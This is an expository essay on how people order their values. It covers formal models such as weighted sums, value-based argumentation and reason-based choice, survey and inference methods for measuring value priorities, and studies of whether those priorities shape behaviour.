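| Argument | Value | Audience that puts life first | Audience that puts property first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: a person may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | Accepts | Accepts |
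| Ownership: it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | Property | Accepts | Rejects |
| Compensation: if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Rejects | Accepts |
| Poverty: nobody should die for being poor, so Hal need not pay | Life | Accepts | Accepts |

An audience that puts life first accepts the argument from poverty, because nothing attacks it. The argument from poverty defeats the argument from compensation, which leaves the argument from ownership without a successful attacker, so the audience accepts that argument too. But the argument from ownership doesn't defeat the argument from necessity, because this audience ranks life above property. The audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin and doesn't have to pay for it.

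The audience that puts property first also accepts the argument from poverty, but for this audience it does not defeat the argument from compensation. The argument from compensation then defeats the argument from ownership, the only one that attacks the argument from necessity. This audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla.

Both audiences therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin, although for different reasons. The order of life and property affects only whether he has to pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if only some do. A new argument can change the result, so an objectively acceptable argument isn't necessarily correct.

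He shows this by adding the argument that Hal endangers Carla's life by using her insulin. This attacks the argument from necessity and also promotes life, so ranking life first no longer protects the argument from necessity. The argument from compensation counters the new argument, because Carla is in no danger if Hal replaces the insulin properly, but only for the audience that ranks property first. For the audience that ranks life first, the argument from poverty has already defeated the argument from compensation. So only people who rank property above life now accept that Hal may save his own life. If Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin, that fact defeats the claim that he endangered her, and both audiences again accept what he did.

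Bench-Capon's *Try To See It My Way* uses a shorter version of the case to show that persuading someone with a different ordering of values requires relying on the listener's ordering. Telling someone who puts property first that life matters more will not convince them that Hal may take the insulin. Pointing out that Hal can replace the insulin might, even if the speaker thinks he doesn't have to.

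Bench-Capon also infers orderings of values from decisions. In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox when Pierson intercepted and killed it. The court found for Pierson, and Bench-Capon's explanation is that it ranked clear rules of ownership above encouraging a useful activity. In *Keeble v Hickergill*, an English case of 1707, a man frightened ducks away from his neighbour's pond out of malice, and the court found for the neighbour. Bench-Capon notes that ranking either property or economic activity above clear rules can explain this decision, which therefore doesn't identify a single ordering.

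The model ignores uncertainty and the degree to which an action promotes a value, as Bench-Capon acknowledges, and both matter in the village. If A's fairness score fell from 9 to 5, Ana's argument from fairness would still defeat Ben's, as long as people agreed that A promoted fairness at all. Arguments for lower-ranked values also can't be combined. If fairness ranks first, an argument from self-determination and another from care for nature each fail against an argument from fairness, however strong they would be together.

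### Reasons and how people weigh them

Standard rational choice theory takes a person's basic preferences as given. Dietrich and List derive them from the person's motivating reasons and a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of reasons. A reason here is a proposition that is true of some options and false of others, such as "every household pays the same", and it is motivating if it may affect what the person prefers.

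To compare two options, the person takes the motivating reasons that are true of each and asks which combination ranks higher. In symbols, if M is the set of motivating reasons and ≥ is the weighing relation, the person weakly prefers *x* to *y* exactly when

{reasons in M that are true of *x*} ≥ {reasons in M that are true of *y*}.

Suppose two considerations can motivate a voter who is choosing between health-care policies: that care is available to everyone, and that it is cheap for her. In her weighing relation, both together rank above universal care alone, universal care alone ranks above cheap care alone, and cheap care alone ranks above neither. If both considerations motivate her, she prefers a universal but expensive policy to a cheap one that leaves some people out. If only the cost motivates her, she prefers the cheap one, although her weighing relation hasn't changed.

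Dietrich and List show that this description fits a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet two conditions. First, the person must be indifferent between two options when the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, when a new reason starts to motivate the person, it must not change their preference between options it isn't true of. For example, if Ana starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, this shouldn't change her preference between two restaurants that serve no wine.

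The second condition may seem too strict. Someone who takes up wine might also become fussier about food and start to prefer an organic restaurant without wine to a burger bar without wine. Dietrich and List reply that he is then also motivated by a new reason, such as the sophistication of the food, which applies to only one of the restaurants. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the condition hard to test, because a defender can explain many apparent exceptions by finding another reason.

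Satisfying both conditions doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking of reasons. Dietrich and List imagine a buyer choosing among three cars, each with exactly two of three qualities: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. When only speed and size motivate her, she prefers the Beetle to the hybrid, so speed outranks size. When only size and greenness motivate her, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so size outranks greenness. When only speed and greenness motivate her, she prefers the hybrid to the Hummer, so greenness outranks speed. Her weighing relation is therefore circular, even though her preferences are consistent in each state of mind.

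The circle is possible because no car has just one of the qualities. If the market also offered a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, the buyer would have to rank those three cars in a single order whenever all three qualities motivated her. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if, for every possible combination of reasons, there is an option of which exactly those reasons are true, the two conditions guarantee a complete and transitive weighing relation. Ana's village is considering only two schemes, so an observer who saw her choose between them in different moods could easily find a circle of this kind that a wider range of schemes would have ruled out.

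A weighted sum is a special case of the theory in which each reason has a fixed weight, whatever other reasons are present. The health-care voter fits this case, with a weight of 2 for universal care and 1 for cheap care. The general theory also covers people for whom the effect of a reason depends on the others. An example that Lorini uses for a different purpose shows why this might be needed. Mary thinks it good to invite her friend Ann to a party and good to invite her friend Bob, but not to invite both, because they have just split up. Her weighing relation can rank "Ann and Bob" below either one alone, which no sum of two positive weights could do.

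In this theory, people can disagree because they weigh the same reasons differently or because they have different reasons. Ben and Ana disagree in the first way. A villager whom fairness doesn't move at all might vote with Ben, but he would disagree with Ana in the second way. Dietrich and List think discussion can help when people's reasons differ, since it can draw someone's attention to a reason or help them understand it vividly, as when a person who has lived through a war describes it. They leave open whether discussion can also change how people weigh their reasons.

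Dietrich and List have since applied the same division more widely. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they allow the properties that motivate a person to vary with the context of the choice. In *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), they describe moral theories in terms of which properties matter in a given context and how they matter.

### What each model needs beyond a ranking

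All three models can represent Ana and Ben, but they require different information about them.

| Model | Grounding | What settles conflicts | Is a ranking of single values enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A score for each option on each value | Weights | Only if every set of weights that fits it favours the same option |
| Value-based argumentation | The arguments, their attacks and the value each promotes | The audience's ordering of values | Yes, if it is complete and has no ties |
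| Reasons and weighing relation | The motivating reasons that are true of each option | A ranking of combinations of reasons | Only if the options differ in simple ways |

Value-based argumentation can reach a choice from a ranking alone, but only because it ignores how much of each value is at stake. It also requires someone to collect the arguments first, and one extra argument can reverse the result, as in Hal's case. The weighted sum accounts for how much of each value is at stake, but it requires scales that mean the same thing to everyone who uses them, and weights that fit those scales.

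The weighing relation needs the most information because it compares combinations of reasons. Three reasons can form eight combinations, counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. A ranking of single values covers only a few of these combinations. If Ana ranks fairness above self-determination and self-determination above care for nature, it doesn't follow that fairness outranks the other two together.

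The models can also give different answers for the same vote. When A's fairness score falls from 9 to 5, Ana chooses B under her original weights but still chooses A under value-based argumentation. Under Dietrich and List's theory, the answer depends on what motivates her. She loses her main reason to vote for A if that reason was that A is fair and she no longer thinks it is, but she keeps it if her reason was that A is fairer than B.

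## Measuring a person's value system

The village examples described how Ana and Ben order their values, but researchers have to find out how real people order theirs. They can ask people how important various values are to them, or infer the order from people's choices and the reasons they give for those choices.

### Ranking and rating

People who complete Rokeach's survey rank his 18 terminal values by importance, then rank his 18 instrumental values separately. They can't rank two values equally, so each ranking orders all 153 pairs of values on its list. They don't compare values across the two lists, which leaves 324 of the 630 possible pairs uncompared. If Ana ranks equality first on one list and honesty first on the other, her answers don't show which matters more to her.

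Schwartz acknowledges that many studies using Rokeach's lists found meaningful relations between values and opinions or behaviour. He objects that the lists leave out important content, such as tradition and power, and that the words are too abstract for people with little education.

In Schwartz's survey, respondents rate 56 values (57 in a later version) as guiding principles in their lives. Each value has a short explanation, such as "equal opportunity for all" after "equality". The scale runs from −1, for values they oppose, through 3, "important", to 7, "of supreme importance". Most points on the scale are at the upper end because people in pre-tests saw most values as at least mildly important. In each list of values, respondents first pick out and rate their most and least important ones, so that they have a sense of how to use the scale before rating the rest. A person's score for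 universalism or security is the average of their ratings for the items that belong to it.

Schwartz prefers ratings to rankings for several reasons. Researchers can use longer lists and add a value without affecting the answers about the others. Respondents can rate two values as equally important, and don't have to compare values they think have no common measure, such as health and social order. They can also report that they oppose a value, which they can't do in a ranking.

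He also argues that rating is closer to how people make choices. In his view, people are usually only loosely aware that their values conflict, and they often avoid the conflict by noticing only one of the values at stake. Ranking, however, requires a sharp decision about every pair. He notes that the researchers Ball-Rokeach and Loges disagree.

Ranking has the advantage of forcing people to make trade-offs. If Ana rates fairness, self-determination and care for nature at 6 each, a researcher can't tell from those ratings how she will vote when the three conflict. Ties are also unavoidable on Schwartz's scale, because anyone who rates 56 values on nine points must give at least seven of them the same rating. Averaging several items breaks many of these ties, but not always in a meaningful way. If a score is the average of four ratings, changing one of them by one point moves the score by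 0.25, which may be enough to put one value above another.

Ranking has the opposite fault. If Ben has no view on whether politeness matters more than cleanliness, he still has to put one above the other, and readers of his answers can't tell this guess from a conviction. The choice of method therefore depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. Ranking suits a researcher who wants to predict votes on solar schemes and so needs to know how people make trade-offs, but not one who wants to find out whether people have a complete ordering, since it produces one regardless.

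### Portraits

Some people find it hard to rate abstract words, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for children from age 11, elderly people, and people whose schooling had not emphasised abstract thinking. It contains 40 short descriptions of people of the respondent's own sex. One portrait, for self-direction, describes a man who likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own original way. Another, for power, describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents say how much each person is like them, choosing one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers infer their values from the answers. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits.

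Respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them, not how similar they are to the person. Schwartz expected that the reverse question would lead people to think of many characteristics of their own that the portrait doesn't mention, and so to overlook a similarity in values.

To check that the portraits and the older survey measure the same thing, he compared the answers of Israeli students who completed both. Correlations between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Each value correlated more strongly with its counterpart than with any other value on the other questionnaire. The group's average ratings of the ten values' importance were almost the same with both methods, with a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that either questionnaire can describe a group. The evidence about individuals is weaker, because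 errors in individual answers tend to cancel out in a group average, and with correlations of 0.44 to 0.70, one student's values could easily rank in a different order on each questionnaire.

Students also completed the portraits twice. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 after two weeks in Israel, and from 0.62 to 0.82 after six weeks in Germany. A high correlation for power means that students who cared more about power than their classmates the first time still did the second time. It doesn't show that each student's ten values stayed in the same order.

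### Best-worst choices

A third method, which researchers also use to study consumers, combines features of ranking and rating. Respondents see a few values at a time and pick only the most and the least important. Suppose Ana sees universalism, self-direction, security and power, and picks universalism as most important and power as least. These two answers settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of values, leaving only self-direction and security uncompared.

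Later sets can fill such gaps. With ten values, a researcher can design 15 sets of four in which each value appears six times and each pair of values appears together twice. A value's score is the number of times the respondent picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, so it ranges from −6 to 6. Respondents can't call everything important, but they never have to order a long list, and two values can still get the same score. The repeated pairs also let the researcher check whether answers are consistent. If Ana puts security above self-direction in one set and below it in another, the researcher learns that she has no firm view about which matters more.

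Best-worst scores always add up to zero, because every set produces one "most" and one "least". Like a ranking, they show how important Ana's values are relative to one another, but not whether she cares about any of them very much.

### Centring

Ratings do contain information about how much people care overall, but researchers often remove it. Some respondents rate nearly everything as highly important, while others keep to the middle of the scale. Researchers can correct for this by centring the ratings, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The table shows the result for four invented villagers.

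| Villager | Fairness | Self-determination | Care for nature | Average | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Dora | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Emil | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Farid | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2, 0, −2 |

Centring preserves the order of a person's values and the distances between them, so it doesn't affect a description of Ana alone. It does affect comparisons between people. Ana seems to care more about fairness than Dora does before centring, but the two look identical afterwards.

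Centring is an improvement if Dora is just a cautious rater. Critics object that she may care less about all three values, and centring would then discard a real difference. Schwartz replies that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance. His argument is convincing for predicting which scheme Ana and Dora will choose, but less convincing for predicting whether they will come to the meeting, since someone who cares more about everything at stake may be more likely to come.

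Emil's case is worse because he opposes care for nature, yet his centred ratings are the same as those of Ana, who considers it more than important. Schwartz used ratings partly because they can record opposition to a value, and centring removes this information.

Centred ratings also depend on which values are on the list. If Ana rated a fourth value at 2, her average would fall to 4.25 and her centred rating for fairness would rise from 1 to 1.75, although she cares about fairness as much as before. Centring can also create negative correlations between values, because each person's centred ratings add up to zero, so a high rating for one value has to go with lower ratings for others. If ten values were unrelated and varied equally, centring alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.11 between them. With three values it would be −0.5, which an analyst could easily mistake for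 a real conflict between values.

According to Schwartz, researchers more often leave the ratings unchanged and control for each person's average in the statistical analysis. He prefers this to standardising, which also divides each person's ratings by how widely they are spread and would make Farid look the same as Ana. Schwartz assumes that the spread reflects how sharply people distinguish between their values. He therefore attributes differences in average to habits of answering and differences in spread to the values themselves, though habits of answering could produce both.

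### Inferring values from points and reasons

People who answer a values questionnaire have to think about values in general. Liscio and colleagues instead tried to estimate value orderings from a decision people were already making, in a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân. In April and May 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. Four annotators identified 18 values in these texts, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five that appeared at least 250 times.

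To convert points into value scores, the researchers counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option, from all participants together, mentioned it. A value's score for one resident is the total points the resident gave to the options that value is relevant to. The table works through their example of a resident who gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. A dash means that the value isn't relevant to the option.

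| Option | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Residents do it themselves | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The market decides | 30 | – | 30 | 30 | – |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Energy storage | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Become a major energy supplier | 20 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
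| **Score** | **100** | **70** | **60** | **80** | **30** |

This resident's estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, then self-determination.

Cost-effectiveness comes first because people mentioned it at least 20 times for every option. It therefore gets all 100 points no matter how a resident divides them, and the other values can at best tie with it. Its first place reflects the grounding, so we can't infer anything about the resident from it.

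The first two options cause a similar problem. All five values are relevant to both, so points for either option raise every value's score equally and can't affect the ranking. On average, participants gave these two options about 51 of their 100 points. A resident who gave all 100 points to "residents do it themselves" would have all five values tied. The rule treats the 305 mentions of self-determination under that option the same as the 20 under energy storage. A grounding with degrees of relevance would have preserved much of this information.

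Liscio and colleagues used the written reasons in several ways. The simplest method ignores the points and ranks values by how many of a resident's explanations mention them. Another uses the reasons only to break ties. If two values have the same score and the resident mentions only one, that one ranks higher.

A third method changes the grounding for the individual resident. Suppose the resident in the table mentions only cooperation when explaining the 30 points for the market. Cost-effectiveness ranked higher, but because the resident didn't mention it, the method treats it as irrelevant to this choice and subtracts the 30 points from its score. Cost-effectiveness falls to 70, and cooperation comes first with 80. The fourth method compares explanations of different options. If someone cites leadership to support the municipality's leadership and self-determination to support the do-it-yourself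 option, the method stops counting leadership towards the do-it-yourself option and self-determination towards the municipality's leadership. The combined method applies the fourth method, then the third, and then breaks ties.

The third method assumes that if someone doesn't mention a value when explaining a choice, that value played no part in it. Scheffler's account of valuing doesn't support this assumption. People may leave out cost, for example, because they think it too obvious to mention.

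### How well the estimates matched human judges

Two judges who were familiar with the consultation read residents' points and explanations and compared pairs of values for each resident. They could rank either value higher, call the two equal or say they didn't know. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. On the comparisons where the judges agreed with each other, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used only points.

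That is a large improvement, but over a weak method, since points alone could never put any value above cost-effectiveness. Ranking values by the number of explanations that mentioned them did almost as well as the combined method, so the points added little. Because the judges read the same explanations that the better methods used, their agreement shows that these methods' rankings are close to what a human reader would infer from the texts, but not that the residents would recognise the rankings as their own.

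The two judges gave the same answer in only 122 (45 per cent) of the 269 comparisons they both assessed, excluding those where either didn't know. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.247, which implies that they would have agreed in about 27 per cent of cases by chance. The comparisons were harder than average because Liscio and colleagues chose pairs of values that their own methods had ranked differently.

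When Liscio and colleagues averaged the rankings of all participants, the method that used reasons alone ranked leadership first, while the combined method ranked cost-effectiveness first and leadership fourth of five. Yet the two methods matched the judges about equally well.

Liscio and colleagues also trained a language model to find the values in residents' explanations, since reading thousands of texts by hand is slow. To measure how much using the model changed the rankings, they used a distance that adds 2 for every pair of values that two rankings put in opposite order and 1 for every pair that only one of them ties, up to a maximum of 20 for five values. Rankings based on the model's labels were on average 1.88 away from those based on the human annotations. By comparison, the rankings from a resident's points and from the same resident's reasons were on average 8 apart, partly because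 people who wrote little had many ties.

The researchers hoped to train the model faster by starting with the residents whose points and reasons conflicted most. In a simulation that used the existing annotations as the residents' answers, this worked no better than choosing residents at random.

### Is there a definite ranking to find?

The judges could have disagreed even if residents had clear rankings of their values. A resident may have written too little for anyone to detect the ranking. The judges may also have understood the values differently, or disagreed about whether a resident's points or reasons were better evidence. But some residents may never have decided whether leadership mattered more to them than cooperation, in which case even a perfect reader couldn't tell which they ranked higher. Liscio and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they didn't ask the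 residents, though they recommend doing so in future.

Asking residents once wouldn't be enough, because the question itself might prompt them to form a view. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites evidence that brief interventions, and even asking people to reflect on their values, can change the priorities they report, although a person's broader hierarchy generally changes only over years. In its own experiment, talking with large language models about decisions in which values conflict temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. People in the comparison group read fixed considerations written by the same models but couldn't reply.

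A temporary shift suggests that people have fairly stable priorities to return to, as do the correlations between students' answers several weeks apart. But it also means that an ordering measured on one afternoon partly reflects what the person has just been discussing. The most likely explanation for all these results is that people have firm views about some pairs of values and loose views about others. A complete ranking doesn't show which pairs are which. Repeated best-worst choices would show more, because people should contradict themselves mainly on the pairs they have no firm view about.

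### Learning groundings and weights from preferences

The Dutch study used a simple rule to fix an initial grounding, and that rule caused much of the trouble. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* describes an algorithm that learns the grounding and the weights together. Its data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

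The algorithm needs two kinds of comparison: which route a traveller chose, and which route does better on each value. The researchers constructed the second kind from the features of the routes. The faster route was better for time and the cheaper one for money. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. When these two features conflicted, as they did in 28 per cent of cases, the algorithm could rank either route as more comfortable.

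It then looks for scores and weights that make the observed choices likely. If the weighted scores of two options *x* and *y* are *s*(*x*) and *s*(*y*), it estimates the probability that the person prefers *x* as

exp(*s*(*x*)) / (exp(*s*(*x*)) + exp(*s*(*y*))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Ana's original weights gave the shared scheme 6.3 and its rival 5.6, so under the formula the probability that she prefers the shared scheme is about 67 per cent. The model therefore allows for some choices that don't fit a person's weights.

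Nine choices are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably, so the algorithm sorts travellers into groups. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best fit their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats these steps. One set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices, and three sets reproduced 84.5 per cent. The table gives averages over ten runs with three groups.

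| Travellers | Weight for time | Weight for money | Weight for comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups are plausible because they fit the purposes of people's trips, which the algorithm hadn't used. Business trips made up 23 per cent of the group that prioritised time but only 9 per cent of the whole sample, and shopping trips were about twice as common as average in the group that prioritised money. But the weights may describe trips rather than people. A traveller might care most about time on the way to a client and most about money on the way to the shops, and the data can't show this because they contain only one kind of trip for each person.

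The large weight for comfort should also be interpreted with caution. With a single group, comfort received 99 per cent of the weight, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because the algorithm could set its own definition of comfort in some cases. "Comfort" may therefore partly mean whatever best predicts people's choices. A similar model trained without any values reproduced about 96 per cent of choices, but its scores no longer matched the comparisons for time, money or comfort. A weighted sum of three recognisable values therefore explains these travellers' choices fairly well, but something it leaves out, or a more complicated way of combining the values, also matters.

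Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to sequences of decisions, so far only with simulated people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) again sorts individuals into groups, but its algorithm also collects new comparisons as it learns. The algorithm reproduced 96.8 per cent of preferences in a simulation of firefighters, compared with 92.2 per cent for the best rival method, and 90.8 per cent in a simulation of car drivers, compared with 89.0 per cent. It sometimes found two value systems that ranked options differently but led to the same behaviour.

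The other paper, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, shows how this can happen with a single person. Their algorithm uses a record of what someone does to search for weights that would make this behaviour the best available. In the firefighter simulation, where the values were professionalism and saving lives at any cost, it recovered the true weights almost exactly. It was less accurate for simulated drivers in Shanghai, whose values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver's true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the algorithm estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights still led to the same choice of routes, except where routes were equally good.

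The algorithm couldn't do better because roads that save time in this simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about efficiency and comfort behaves like one who also cares a little about sustainability. It still ranked the values correctly for this driver, and for every other simulated driver who gave the three values different weights. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of routes, including poor ones the driver would never take, the estimated weights gave the right preference in 95 per cent of cases. The remaining 5 per cent suggest that asking the driver to compare routes she would never choose could help tell the two sets of weights apart.

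## Whether value orderings affect behaviour

A questionnaire may show that Ana puts fairness above self-determination, but this ordering may not affect what she does. Even if her values do influence her, her behaviour may depend only on whether she cares about fairness, not on where she ranks it. To show that the ordering matters, researchers need to find people who share a value but act differently because they differ in how much they care about a competing one.

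### A game with two values at stake

Schwartz describes a study that comes close to this. Ninety Israeli students completed his values survey and then played a game for money with an anonymous partner from their group. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money with their partner, and received what they kept plus whatever the partner gave them. The cooperative choice was to keep the equivalent of €1 and give €0.80. No other choice gave the partner more, but it meant keeping €0.20 less than the student could have. One of the other choices maximised the student's own takings, and the other maximised their lead over the partner.

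Schwartz expected students who valued benevolence to cooperate more and those who valued power to cooperate less. He thought universalism would matter less than benevolence, because cooperating in this game is more a matter of ordinary decency than of social justice. He divided the students into four groups by splitting them at the median on benevolence and on power. Among students high on benevolence and low on power, 87 per cent cooperated. In each of the other three groups, between 35 and 43 per cent did.

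Students who gave benevolence high importance cooperated often unless they also gave power high importance, in which case they cooperated about as rarely as students who cared little about benevolence. An observer therefore had to know how much a student cared about both values to predict what the student would do.

The result only partly fits a simple trade-off between the two values, which predicts that students low on benevolence and high on power would cooperate least, with the two mixed groups in between. Instead, all three groups cooperated at similar rates. The study was probably too small to detect such differences, since the groups averaged 22 or 23 students and the gap between 35 and 43 per cent is about two people. It also measured values the students already held, so something else, such as how much they trusted strangers, might explain both their answers and their choices.

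### Voting and political activism

Schwartz reports two larger studies of behaviour outside the laboratory. The table shows how strongly each value correlated with the behaviour in all three studies. A positive number means that people who gave the value more importance were more likely to cooperate, vote for the centre-right, or take part in politics.

| Value | Cooperation in the game (Israel, 90 people) | Vote for the centre-right (Italy, 2,849) | Political activism (France, 1,244) |
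|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −0.37 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Achievement | −0.19 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Hedonism | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Self-direction | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Universalism | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Tradition | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Conformity | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Security | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.31 |

The Italian study, by Caprara and colleagues, covered the 2001 election. The centre-right coalition campaigned for the market economy, security, and family and national values, while the centre-left campaigned for social welfare, equality and tolerance. The researchers expected people who gave more importance to power and security to vote centre-right, and those who gave more importance to universalism to vote centre-left. Adults in the Rome region completed the questionnaire of short portraits and said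 how they had voted. The correlations in the table, which control for gender, age, income and education, fit the prediction. Age, gender, income, education, occupation and marital status each correlated with the vote at less than 0.08. Values explained almost three times as much of the variation in votes as the "Big Five" personality traits.

People in France reported how many of nine legal political acts, such as contacting a politician or boycotting a product, they had performed in the past year. Universalism had the strongest positive correlation with activism, and security the strongest negative one. The correlations generally decline from universalism to security around Schwartz's circle of values, as his theory predicts. Stimulation is an exception, with a higher correlation than its position implies. Schwartz suggests that some people take part in politics partly for the excitement.

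The negative correlations bear on ordering because they suggest that people also respond to the values an act would harm. Centring the scores could explain part of this pattern, but only a small part. If only benevolence were related to cooperation, and people's ratings of the ten values were otherwise unrelated, centring would produce a correlation of about −0.04 between power and cooperation, compared with the actual correlation of −0.37.

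In one respect the vote is weaker evidence than the game, because the table treats each value separately and so doesn't show whether voters who cared about both universalism and security voted differently from those who cared only about universalism. The Italians also answered after the election, and some may have adopted their coalition's outlook because they already supported it. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, writes that people prefer policies that seem to come from their own party partly because they value loyalty to their group. So a voter's values could influence their politics without the voter comparing the two coalitions' proposals.

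### From a value to an act

Schwartz proposes four processes by which values lead to action. The first is activation. A value affects behaviour only when something brings it to mind, consciously or not. A job offer may activate achievement, and a car accident may activate security. More important values come to mind more easily.

The second process is attraction. Once a value is active, actions that serve it become more appealing and actions that threaten it become less so, often before the person has weighed the options. A challenging job may attract someone who values stimulation and alarm someone who values security.

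Values also affect what people notice. Schwartz imagines two women considering the same job. One notices how much independence it offers, and the other notices how it would affect her social life. Even if each noticed both, they would weigh them differently. Finally, people plan more carefully for goals that matter more to them. Planning makes them think about the advantages of an action rather than its drawbacks, makes them more confident that they can achieve the goal, and helps them persist when they meet obstacles.

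If this account is right, an ordering can affect a choice without the person ever comparing two values. In the weighted sum used earlier for the village vote, Ana considers every value and gives fairness the most weight. But fairness might also decide her vote because unequal bills are the first thing she notices about a scheme, and she never thinks much about the freedom it would take away. Ben could overlook the bills in the same way. Someone who saw only their votes couldn't tell whether they had weighed all the values or overlooked some.

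There is some evidence that values influence choices by making some options more attractive. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019) describes a study in which people read about hypothetical situations and chose between two actions that expressed different values. Their values predicted both how attractive they found each action and which one they chose. Once the researchers controlled for attractiveness, values had no further effect on the choice, as one would expect if attractiveness explains the link between them. In another study, values predicted people's attitudes to natural foods, and those attitudes in turn affected what they preferred to buy. The evidence from the hypothetical situations is limited, however, because calling an imaginary action attractive is not very different from choosing it.

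### Bringing a value to mind

The studies of the game, the vote and activism can't show that values cause behaviour, because the researchers only measured people's values and didn't manipulate them. Experiments that activate values can provide stronger evidence. In six studies reported in *Motivated decision-making*, Verplanken and Holland (2002) measured how central certain values were to people's view of themselves and tested when those values affected their choices. In one, a seemingly unrelated task brought environmental values to mind, which made participants who cared about them more likely to choose the more environmentally friendly television. In another, the researchers made people focus on themselves, and those with central altruistic values then donated in line with them. Acting against a value in one context could also lead people to make choices that fitted it in another.

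Verplanken and Holland concluded that values affected behaviour only if they were both active and central to the self. Reminding people of a value therefore had different effects depending on how much the value mattered to them. This is better evidence for the role of importance than a correlation alone, because the experimenters controlled the reminder. But they did not control how central the value was, and a value can be central to someone without ranking above their other central values.

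A value may also have to be relevant to the matter at hand. Oyserman reports that people who value loyalty and acceptance of authority trust the government more when thinking about its decisions on defence spending, but not when thinking about health care.

*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) tested whether activating one value also weakens behaviour that serves an opposing one. The experiments used priming, or exposing people to an idea in one task to see whether it affects what they do in the next. In one experiment, participants unscrambled sentences containing words for certain values or, in the control group, the names of furniture. Priming achievement made people more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, while priming benevolence had the reverse effects. In two other experiments, priming security made people behave more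 cleanly and less curiously, and priming self-direction did the opposite.

These results fit the idea that people trade opposing values against each other, because words about success were enough to reduce helpfulness. They also suggest that the balance between two values can shift for a few minutes without a lasting change in the person's priorities. But psychologists have failed to reproduce several well-known priming experiments from the same period, so these findings need independent replication.

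### Changing the ordering itself

The most direct test is to change how people order their values and see whether their behaviour changes. Rokeach tried this with a method called self-confrontation. The main study took place at Michigan State University, and McLellan (1974) describes the procedure in detail in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*.

Students ranked Rokeach's 18 terminal values, then guessed how other students at the university had ranked them. The experimenter showed them the actual average ranking by 298 students, which had freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that students seemed to care much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The participants compared this ranking with their own, then said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it.

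Next they saw a second table, in which students who had taken part in the movement ranked equality fifth and freedom sixth, while students who didn't sympathise with it ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights might be indifferent to other people's freedom. The participants again compared their own rankings with the table, then said whether they were satisfied with where they had put each value. Students in the control group only ranked their values.

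Rokeach's team tested the students again after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. The treated students generally ranked both equality and freedom higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, the treated students' attitudes to race had also moved further towards equality than the control group's. The researchers observed behaviour outside the experiment for up to 21 months. The treated students acted to promote equality significantly more often than the control group, for example by joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

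Rokeach attributed these changes to dissatisfaction with oneself. A student might think of himself as fair-minded but rank equality near the bottom of his list, without ever having noticed the conflict. Rokeach meant his method to reveal an inconsistency that already existed, unlike experiments that create one, for instance by getting people to act against their attitudes. In his theory, students changed their values to fit their idea of themselves, and changes in their attitudes and behaviour followed.

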